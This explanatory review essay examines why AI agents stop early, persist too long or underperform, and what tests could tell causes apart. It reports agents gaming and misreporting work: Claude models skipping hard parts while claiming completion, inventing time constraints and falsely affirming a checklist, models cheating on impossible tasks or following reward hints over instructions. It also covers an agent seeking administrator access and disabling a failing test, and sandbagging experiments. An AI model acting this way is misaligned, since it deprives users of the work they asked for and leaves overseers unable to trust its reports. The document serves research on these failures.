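Preferences did not affect the writing contest, but they do seem to affect how long some models persist. In an exploratory test in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked a model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The sending tool returned an error every time, usually with advice to wait and try again. They counted how many times the model tried before giving up, in 50 runs for each recipient. Separately, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a $10 donation to go to that recipient.

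Models tried more often for recipients they rated higher. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each correlation is based on only about fifteen recipients, so a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for Claude and from −0.1 to 0.8 for Gemini. The correlation was positive for all three models, but its strength is very uncertain.

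Besides liking, choice affected how long some models persisted. Claude and Gemini persisted longest when they could choose the recipient themselves, longer than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern. In the free-choice condition, 68% of Gemini's runs reached the limit of 300 turns, after about 149 attempts each, so the reported averages understate its persistence.

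Caution could also explain part of the correlation. All three models refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 refused in at least 47 of 50 runs for each of three recipients connected with American political parties. The researchers excluded refusals from the analysis, but a model with doubts about a recipient might still agree to the payment and then treat the first error as a reason to stop. It would look less persistent for recipients it disliked even if it never tried harder for those it liked. That would fit the asymmetry in the writing contest.

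### Why liking might affect retries but not essays

In the payment experiment, the model has to decide whether to try again after each failed payment, and a slight preference can change that decision many times in a row. In the essay experiment, the model writes 250 to 400 words in one go, with no similar decision to make. Writing a better essay would mean improving hundreds of small choices of words and arguments, none of which has much to do with pandas.

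Other results fit this explanation. In the main part of their paper, Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards that side. A model can trigger the donation by picking a different number, without doing better work.

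Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a similar division within the same models. They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. When users asked where to donate, the models' advice closely followed these rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the reverse, and two showed no relation. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred.

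Answering a yes-or-no question with almost no written reasoning leaves little room for effort to vary, so that part of the study was unlikely to find much. Slama and colleagues also tested agents on longer tasks that involved tools and found no effect of preference, but they compared only ten recipients per model and had too few runs to detect a small effect. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, which can miss extra effort because an agent can work longer without getting more of the task right. Betley and colleagues counted attempts, which can rise even when success is impossible.

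The choice of models may also matter. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available because of cost, whereas the money-transfer test used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Slama and colleagues did use frontier models and still found almost nothing, which suggests that the conflicting results are due more to differences in the task and the measure than to the models. To test this, researchers could give the same models the same list of recipients in both settings. For example, the writing contest could use a submission tool that keeps failing, so that the judges' verdicts and the number of retries come from the same runs.

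### Amount of reward, chance of credit or wording

Wording has the clearest effect on effort. The exhortation improved writing in almost every combination of model and task, although it changed neither the prize nor the chance that a better entry would win. The discouraging passages lowered quality in all five models that Nahum and colleagues tested. In both cases, the researchers more or less told the model how hard to work.

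The evidence that models respond to whether their work will count at all is good but less certain. Partial credit had the largest effect of any prompt change described here, and both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently depending on what would earn credit or what a grader would check. But these prompts also told the models what the graders wanted. Models also sometimes keep working after being told that the work won't count. In another test, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost reached a target for speeding up a web page when they were told that the project was cancelled, that nobody would keep their changes and that no further work was needed. Both often carried on. Being close to the target may have influenced them more than whether anyone would use the result.

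The evidence is weakest for an effect of the amount offered. Offering a trillion dollars worked no better than offering a thousand, larger gaps in utility did not reliably improve writing, and DeepSeek did not cheat more when honest work earned less partial credit. The first two results come from offers that a model has little reason to believe, or that are unrelated to how anyone would score its answer. DeepSeek could read the code that calculated its reward, so that result is harder to dismiss, though it comes from one model and one small puzzle.

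The type-error task could separate these influences. Every prompt would state that fixing the existing errors is part of the job. The experimenters would vary whether partial repairs earn credit and, independently, whether the whole task is worth 1 point or 100. If the clarity of the prompt explains the original result, all versions should produce many repairs. If the model's effort depends on whether its work counts, partial credit should still increase repairs. A difference in repairs between the 1-point and 100-point versions would be the first good sign that an ordinary model, without training like e1's, adjusts its effort to the size of a named reward.

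### How training changes the response to the word "reward"

Reinforcement learning may make models more attentive to cues about reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test on successive versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn more reward. A model that outputs an odd number has followed the hint instead of the instruction.

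The version from late in training followed the hint more often than the early version. The training in between was meant to make the model more capable, not to teach it to respond to such hints. The model also became more likely to follow the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". So it took account of whether a higher value would be good, rather than following any conspicuous hint.

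The late version also followed the hint when decoding it took effort. The researchers wrote the hint in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read, and the model decoded it by reasoning alone. Warnings that a human would review its reasoning reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, and the model sometimes generated arguments that the warning was a bluff.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often, probably because OpenAI gave it safety training afterwards. The results from the late version may therefore exaggerate how strongly deployed models respond to such words. Except in the decoding case, the test measures only which answer a model picks, not how much effort it makes. Running the type-error task on the early and late versions, with and without partial credit, would show whether the same training also makes effort more sensitive to how a prompt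 describes the grading.

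## Early stopping and careless work in use, and how to tell the causes apart

Researchers know what good work looks like on test tasks they wrote themselves, but someone who gives an agent a large real job may not know this and may discover only later that parts are missing. In April 2026, Redwood Research published one researcher's account of repeatedly having this problem with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models tended to stop before finishing a large job, skip the harder parts and then report that the work was complete.

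The account has no control group and gives few counts. Its author also used the models in an unusual way. Much of the work was very difficult, hard to check and unlike ordinary programming, and agents often ran for long periods without supervision. The author expects people who work closely with a model on routine code to see fewer of these problems. Some other users told the author that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

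### What the models left out

One project was to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and try some variations. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model which has learned that A is B often fails to infer that B is A. The author told Opus 4.5 that it was working on its own and should be thorough. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report.

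Another job was to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one operation wait while others run, and to make it interruptible at several points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added no interruption points and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. When the author asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

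The models were most likely to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check with a program. On writing and conceptual work, where automatic checks help least, they seemed to "barely try at all". The author thinks this has partly different causes from the early stopping.

Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, but its early stopping tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. If it stopped only because it was running out of context, it would have continued for longer, so it looks more like it was responding to the amount of work it had already done. Opus 4.6 also left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5 did.

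### Attempts to prevent it

The author first gave Opus 4.5 written instructions to work thoroughly and resist its tendency to stop early, but the model often ignored them. A checklist to complete before stopping helped somewhat, and a second copy of the model acting as a reviewer helped more. Still, when the reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would describe it as future work, cite time constraints that did not exist, or use its budget as an excuse if it had one.

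The author then set up the software so that the model could stop only after writing a sentence saying it had gone through the whole checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't.

A separate planning agent was more useful. It split the job into smaller tasks, reviewed what each worker had done and added a task for anything missing. The author estimates that measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. But with one such measure, a very thorough checklist, Opus 4.6 spent so long on unproductive checks that its work got worse overall.

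The models did more of the work when something else in the system insisted on it, so inability can't account for all the omissions.

### How training might reward an omission

A Redwood Research author suspects that grading on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail. Suppose a grader deducts 0.2 from the score if it detects either an error in a difficult part of a report or that the part is missing. If an attempt has a 40% chance of producing an error the grader detects, attempting the part loses 0.08 on average. If the grader detects only one omission in ten, leaving the part out loses 0.02 on average.

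Skipping the part therefore scores better even if extra work has no drawback in itself. In the earlier calculations, a grader that barely distinguished good work from bad reduced effort only when effort also had such a drawback, whereas here attempting the part can itself lose reward.

The author also suggests that training gave the models a reason to finish early. A length penalty would do this, and some kinds can even reinforce short failures, as the calculations on training updates showed. Or the training software may have cut off rollouts that outgrew the context window, so a model that kept working risked losing the whole reward. The author presents these causes as guesses.

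The author attributes the behaviour to a collection of learned tendencies that make work look successful, not to sabotage or a hidden goal, and calls it "apparent-success-seeking". The failed countermeasures suggest a habit more than a judgement about what the user would accept. When the author questioned the model about its excuses, it agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop and that this was bad behaviour, yet the author kept having to rule out new excuses. The model's explanation is weak evidence of its motives, since another model that read the same transcript might have offered it too. However, the model responded much more readily to a hint from a human than to a complaint from an AI reviewer, so its behaviour did depend on who gave the feedback.

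The author gave a probability of about 70% that within a year, by April 2027, these problems would be much reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as close to the limits of future models as the author's own tasks were to the limits of the models used. The author was more confident of improvement in early stopping than in overselling, and thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

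### What evaluations of newer models found

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the new model, Anthropic calls it the "best-aligned model that we have released to date". A Redwood Research author, judging only from public documents, expected a modest improvement. Mythos still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks, much as earlier models had, despite clear instructions not to. A fixed set of tests also gets easier as models improve, while careless work appears mainly on tasks near a model's limits.

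Later evaluations used work closer to what people do in their jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by the standards the group applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

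In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Reading a few of the failed runs would probably have revealed the mistake, but the outcome doesn't show whether Astra didn't read them or read them without understanding the problem.

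Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on the group's work, and none met the group's standard for employees. A model might fall short on such tasks because it settles for its first attempt. That would look like low effort, but poor judgement could also cause it, because an agent that overrates its own draft has no reason to revise it.

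A test with a large budget gives some evidence about whether a model is unable to do a task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for the slower training its own method caused, and Fable 5 achieved none.

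Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Measured in computing time, this was a lot of effort, but much of it went into raising the reported score instead of finding a better method.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing the paper's method. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't either when it had the paper's text. The models apparently had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This suggests that they lacked the ability, though Fable 5.1 might have succeeded if it had persisted.

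The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Better software around the models may account for some of the rise. The judges compare finished work, so the index can't show how many failures came from too little effort.

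### Agents that carry on too long

Agents can also keep working when they should stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable code-repair tasks and added obstacles, some of which an agent could not remove by itself. In one version, the source code folder was read-only, and only someone with higher privileges could change that.

For each obstacle, the researchers defined what an agent had to see before it could know it needed help. If a software package was missing, the agent also had to try to install or download it and fail. Agents had seen enough after about 7.5 steps on average, and a run could last 80 steps.

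Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When a task needed outside help, the models gathered enough evidence to show it in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they still continued until the budget ran out. In one run with the read-only folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5 but kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

Chen and colleagues next gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, so many of the agents could recognise that they were stuck and act on it once they had an acceptable way to stop. The tool also led to a few premature handoffs of problems that would have cleared. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, but it did benefit from a separate program that spotted the evidence and prompted a review of the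 remaining work. This program raised the share of tasks the model solved after the obstacle had cleared, from 7.6% to 21.8%.

In ordinary coding tasks, agents often keep working after they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's changes after every step and later ran the hidden official tests on each version. In Qwen3-Coder's successful runs on a set of Python tasks, a correct fix first existed at step 30 and the run ended at step 48 (both medians). Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and worked for another 10 steps.

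Much of this extra work was sensible. Roughly half to two thirds of the later steps were checks, and an agent that can't see the official tests has to do some checking. But in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong fix. In those cases the agent was able to solve the task and made the effort, but did not recognise that it had finished.

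Cim and colleagues also found that an agent's first edit was correct in 38 to 82% of the runs that reached a correct fix. Trusting a first attempt would therefore do little harm on many coding tasks. If agents learned this habit from coding, it could make their research worse.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on training environments, offers a possible reason why agents persist too long. An environment may have no simulated user for the agent to report back to, so an agent that admits it is stuck earns nothing, while one that keeps trying occasionally succeeds. Developers can add impossible tasks and reward the agent for recognising them, but the problem in these tasks may be obvious quickly, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. The agent could then learn to admit defeat early in a task but never after it has worked for a long time. The essay's author calls the argument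 speculative and has no direct evidence about how companies simulate users.

This seems to conflict with the experience of the Redwood Research author, whose models became more inclined to stop after doing a lot of work. Differences in grading might explain both. If a grader runs tests, an agent that stops without a working fix gets no reward, so it may as well continue. If a grader reads a report, an agent that stops halfway may still score well if the report looks complete. The same agent could then work too long on an impossible bug fix and stop too soon on a research summary. An experiment could check this by giving one model both kinds of task, interrupting it after the same number of tokens in each, and offering it the chance to stop.

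### Explanations for a skimmed summary

The agent that opened four of the twenty papers and wrote two fluent pages may have been unable to do better. Some models lose track of details across long documents, and an agent that got more confused with each paper would gain little by opening the rest.

The model may also have had too little practice. Developers can produce large numbers of tasks that a program can grade, but good research summaries are expensive because experts have to write or judge them. A model trained on few good examples may not have learned what a thorough summary contains, and so may fall short even with a lot of effort. Examples are scarce and rewards are weak for the same reason, which is that summaries are hard to grade. The two problems therefore usually occur together, and their effects can't be separated in ordinary use.

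An agent may also stop early because it overrates its work and thinks it has finished. The Claude models' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because they usually admitted that work was missing as soon as the author asked. A model that thought it had finished should have said so. But the question may have prompted the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time, so its answer doesn't show whether it knew work was missing when it stopped.

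A habit learned from costs in training fits the Claude reports well. It would explain why the models invented time constraints, quit late in long jobs and skipped the parts that a grader would find hard to check. However, the account's author favours this kind of explanation, and none of the countermeasures was designed to prove it wrong. The author also changed several things at once, which is a good way to get the work done but makes it hard to tell what caused the problem.

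Finally, the agent may have held back on purpose.

### Evidence of sandbagging

Sandbagging requires a purpose, and the experiments reviewed in *Lessons from a Chimp* vary in how strongly they show one. In the paper that introduced the term, researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, though it answered correctly under other instructions. This shows that a model can hide what it knows when told to, but not that it would do so on its own.

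In a second experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model then did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is stronger evidence because the model scored low to serve its goal, without being instructed to, but the prompt still supplied both the goal and the reason to hide ability. Developers can also train models to underperform on purpose.

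A user who wants twenty papers summarised normally gives the agent no such reason. Models wrote weaker entries for harmful causes in the writing contest, so an agent might also do worse work because it objects to the task itself. A summary of medical research seems unlikely to prompt such an objection.

A model may deliberately score low for reasons other than hiding its ability. Researchers trained OpenAI's o4-mini to avoid covert misbehaviour, then trained one version further to make it more capable. They gave both versions questions meant to reveal whether a model would underperform in order to be deployed. The version without the extra training deliberately underperformed in none of 600 attempts, and the more capable version did so in 14. If both were equally likely to do this, all 14 cases would come from the same version only about once in 8,000 times.

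In many of these cases, the model had reasoned about the test's purpose and grading. It sometimes concluded, wrongly, that the developers wanted a low score, and it deliberately underperformed to satisfy the graders, not because it wanted to be deployed. The researchers think this is probably only part of the explanation, and they left the analysis out of their final paper because they had not had time to validate it as thoroughly as they wanted.

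A careless summary could have a similar cause. An agent might take a short request to mean that the user wants a quick overview, and so decide not to open most of the papers. It would be deliberately working less than it could while trying to do what the user wanted.

### Tests and what each explanation predicts

A user or developer can change one thing about the task and see whether the work improves. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a task like the summary; it does not report results.

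| Change | Inability | Too little practice | Misjudging when work is finished | Habit learned from costs in training | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a larger payoff | No improvement | No improvement | Little or none | Improvement only if training linked such offers to reward | Improvement only if the offer outweighs the reason for holding back |
| Ask directly for thoroughness | More work, little improvement | More work, some improvement | Improvement if the request says what complete work includes | Improvement, but the habit may return in a long task | Depends on the reason for holding back |
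| Enlarge the budget | Improvement only if the old limit was too tight | Improvement only if the old limit was too tight | Little or none | Little, unless the agent was stopping to stay within the limit | Little or none |
| Make quality checkable | The agent finds errors it can't fix | The agent fixes some errors | Large improvement | Improvement in whatever the check covers | Perhaps just enough improvement to pass |
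| Train further on good examples | Little improvement | Steady improvement as examples are added | Improvement if the examples show when to stop | Large improvement from a few examples | Large improvement, unless the model also holds back in training |

Of these tests, promising the agent a larger payoff gives the weakest evidence when it has no effect, because the agent may never have learned to connect such offers with reward. The same problem arose with Parkinson's patients who were indifferent to money. An experimenter should first find an offer that changes something else, such as which of two tasks the agent chooses. If the agent does improve, the result can still mislead if the prompt also made the task clearer, as the promise of partial credit for fixing type errors may have done.

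If an agent does better work on the same task when asked to be thorough, it was capable of more than it first did. The improvement is only weak evidence about the motive. Suppose the request improves the work 80% of the time when the cause is a habit and 60% of the time when it is sandbagging. If a habit was ten times as likely as sandbagging before the test, an improvement makes it only about thirteen times as likely. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that the agent was incapable of better work, since Opus 4.5 often ignored instructions to be thorough but did more of the work when a reviewer and a planning agent checked it.

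A larger budget is informative only if the experimenter records how much of it the agent uses. An agent that stops after 300,000 tokens when it could have used a million did not run out of tokens, although it might have been saving them. Stating the budget can also change the behaviour being tested, as when the Claude models treated a budget as an excuse to stop, so Redwood Research's author suggests setting budgets higher than a user otherwise would. If a bigger budget raises the score, the agent may just have had more chances to succeed by luck, as when Fable 5 and Sol repeated their training runs.

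A user could make quality checkable by asking for a table with one row per paper, giving its main result and a sentence that supports it, and having a program confirm that each sentence appears in the paper. The program makes omissions harder to hide, but at the same time the agent can see from the empty rows exactly what finished work looks like.

Two sets of runs would separate these effects, with the table requested in both and the program mentioned in only one. If the agent misjudged when it was finished, requesting the table should solve most of the problem. If it does only as much as a grader will notice, mentioning the program should improve the work further. Neither set would show that the summary was good, because an agent can copy a sentence from each abstract without weighing the evidence in any of the papers.

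Only a developer, or a user with access to the model's parameters, can train the model further on good examples. If fifty good summaries bring most of the improvement that five thousand do, the model probably had most of the necessary skill already, since fifty examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch. However, the training could remove either a habit or a motive for holding back, and the improved model would not show which had been there. If the work doesn't improve, the examples may have been poor, or the model may have learned to imitate the length and tone of a good summary without doing the reading that a good summary requires.

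None of the five changes directly tests whether a model is underperforming on purpose. An experimenter could test this by keeping the task and the grading fixed and changing only what a high score leads to, such as deployment in one version and withdrawal in another. A model that is careless out of habit should score about the same in both versions, while a sandbagging model should score lower when a high score has a consequence it would avoid. The prompt should also state plainly that the developers want the highest score the model can achieve, so that the kind of misunderstanding seen in o4-mini can't explain the difference.
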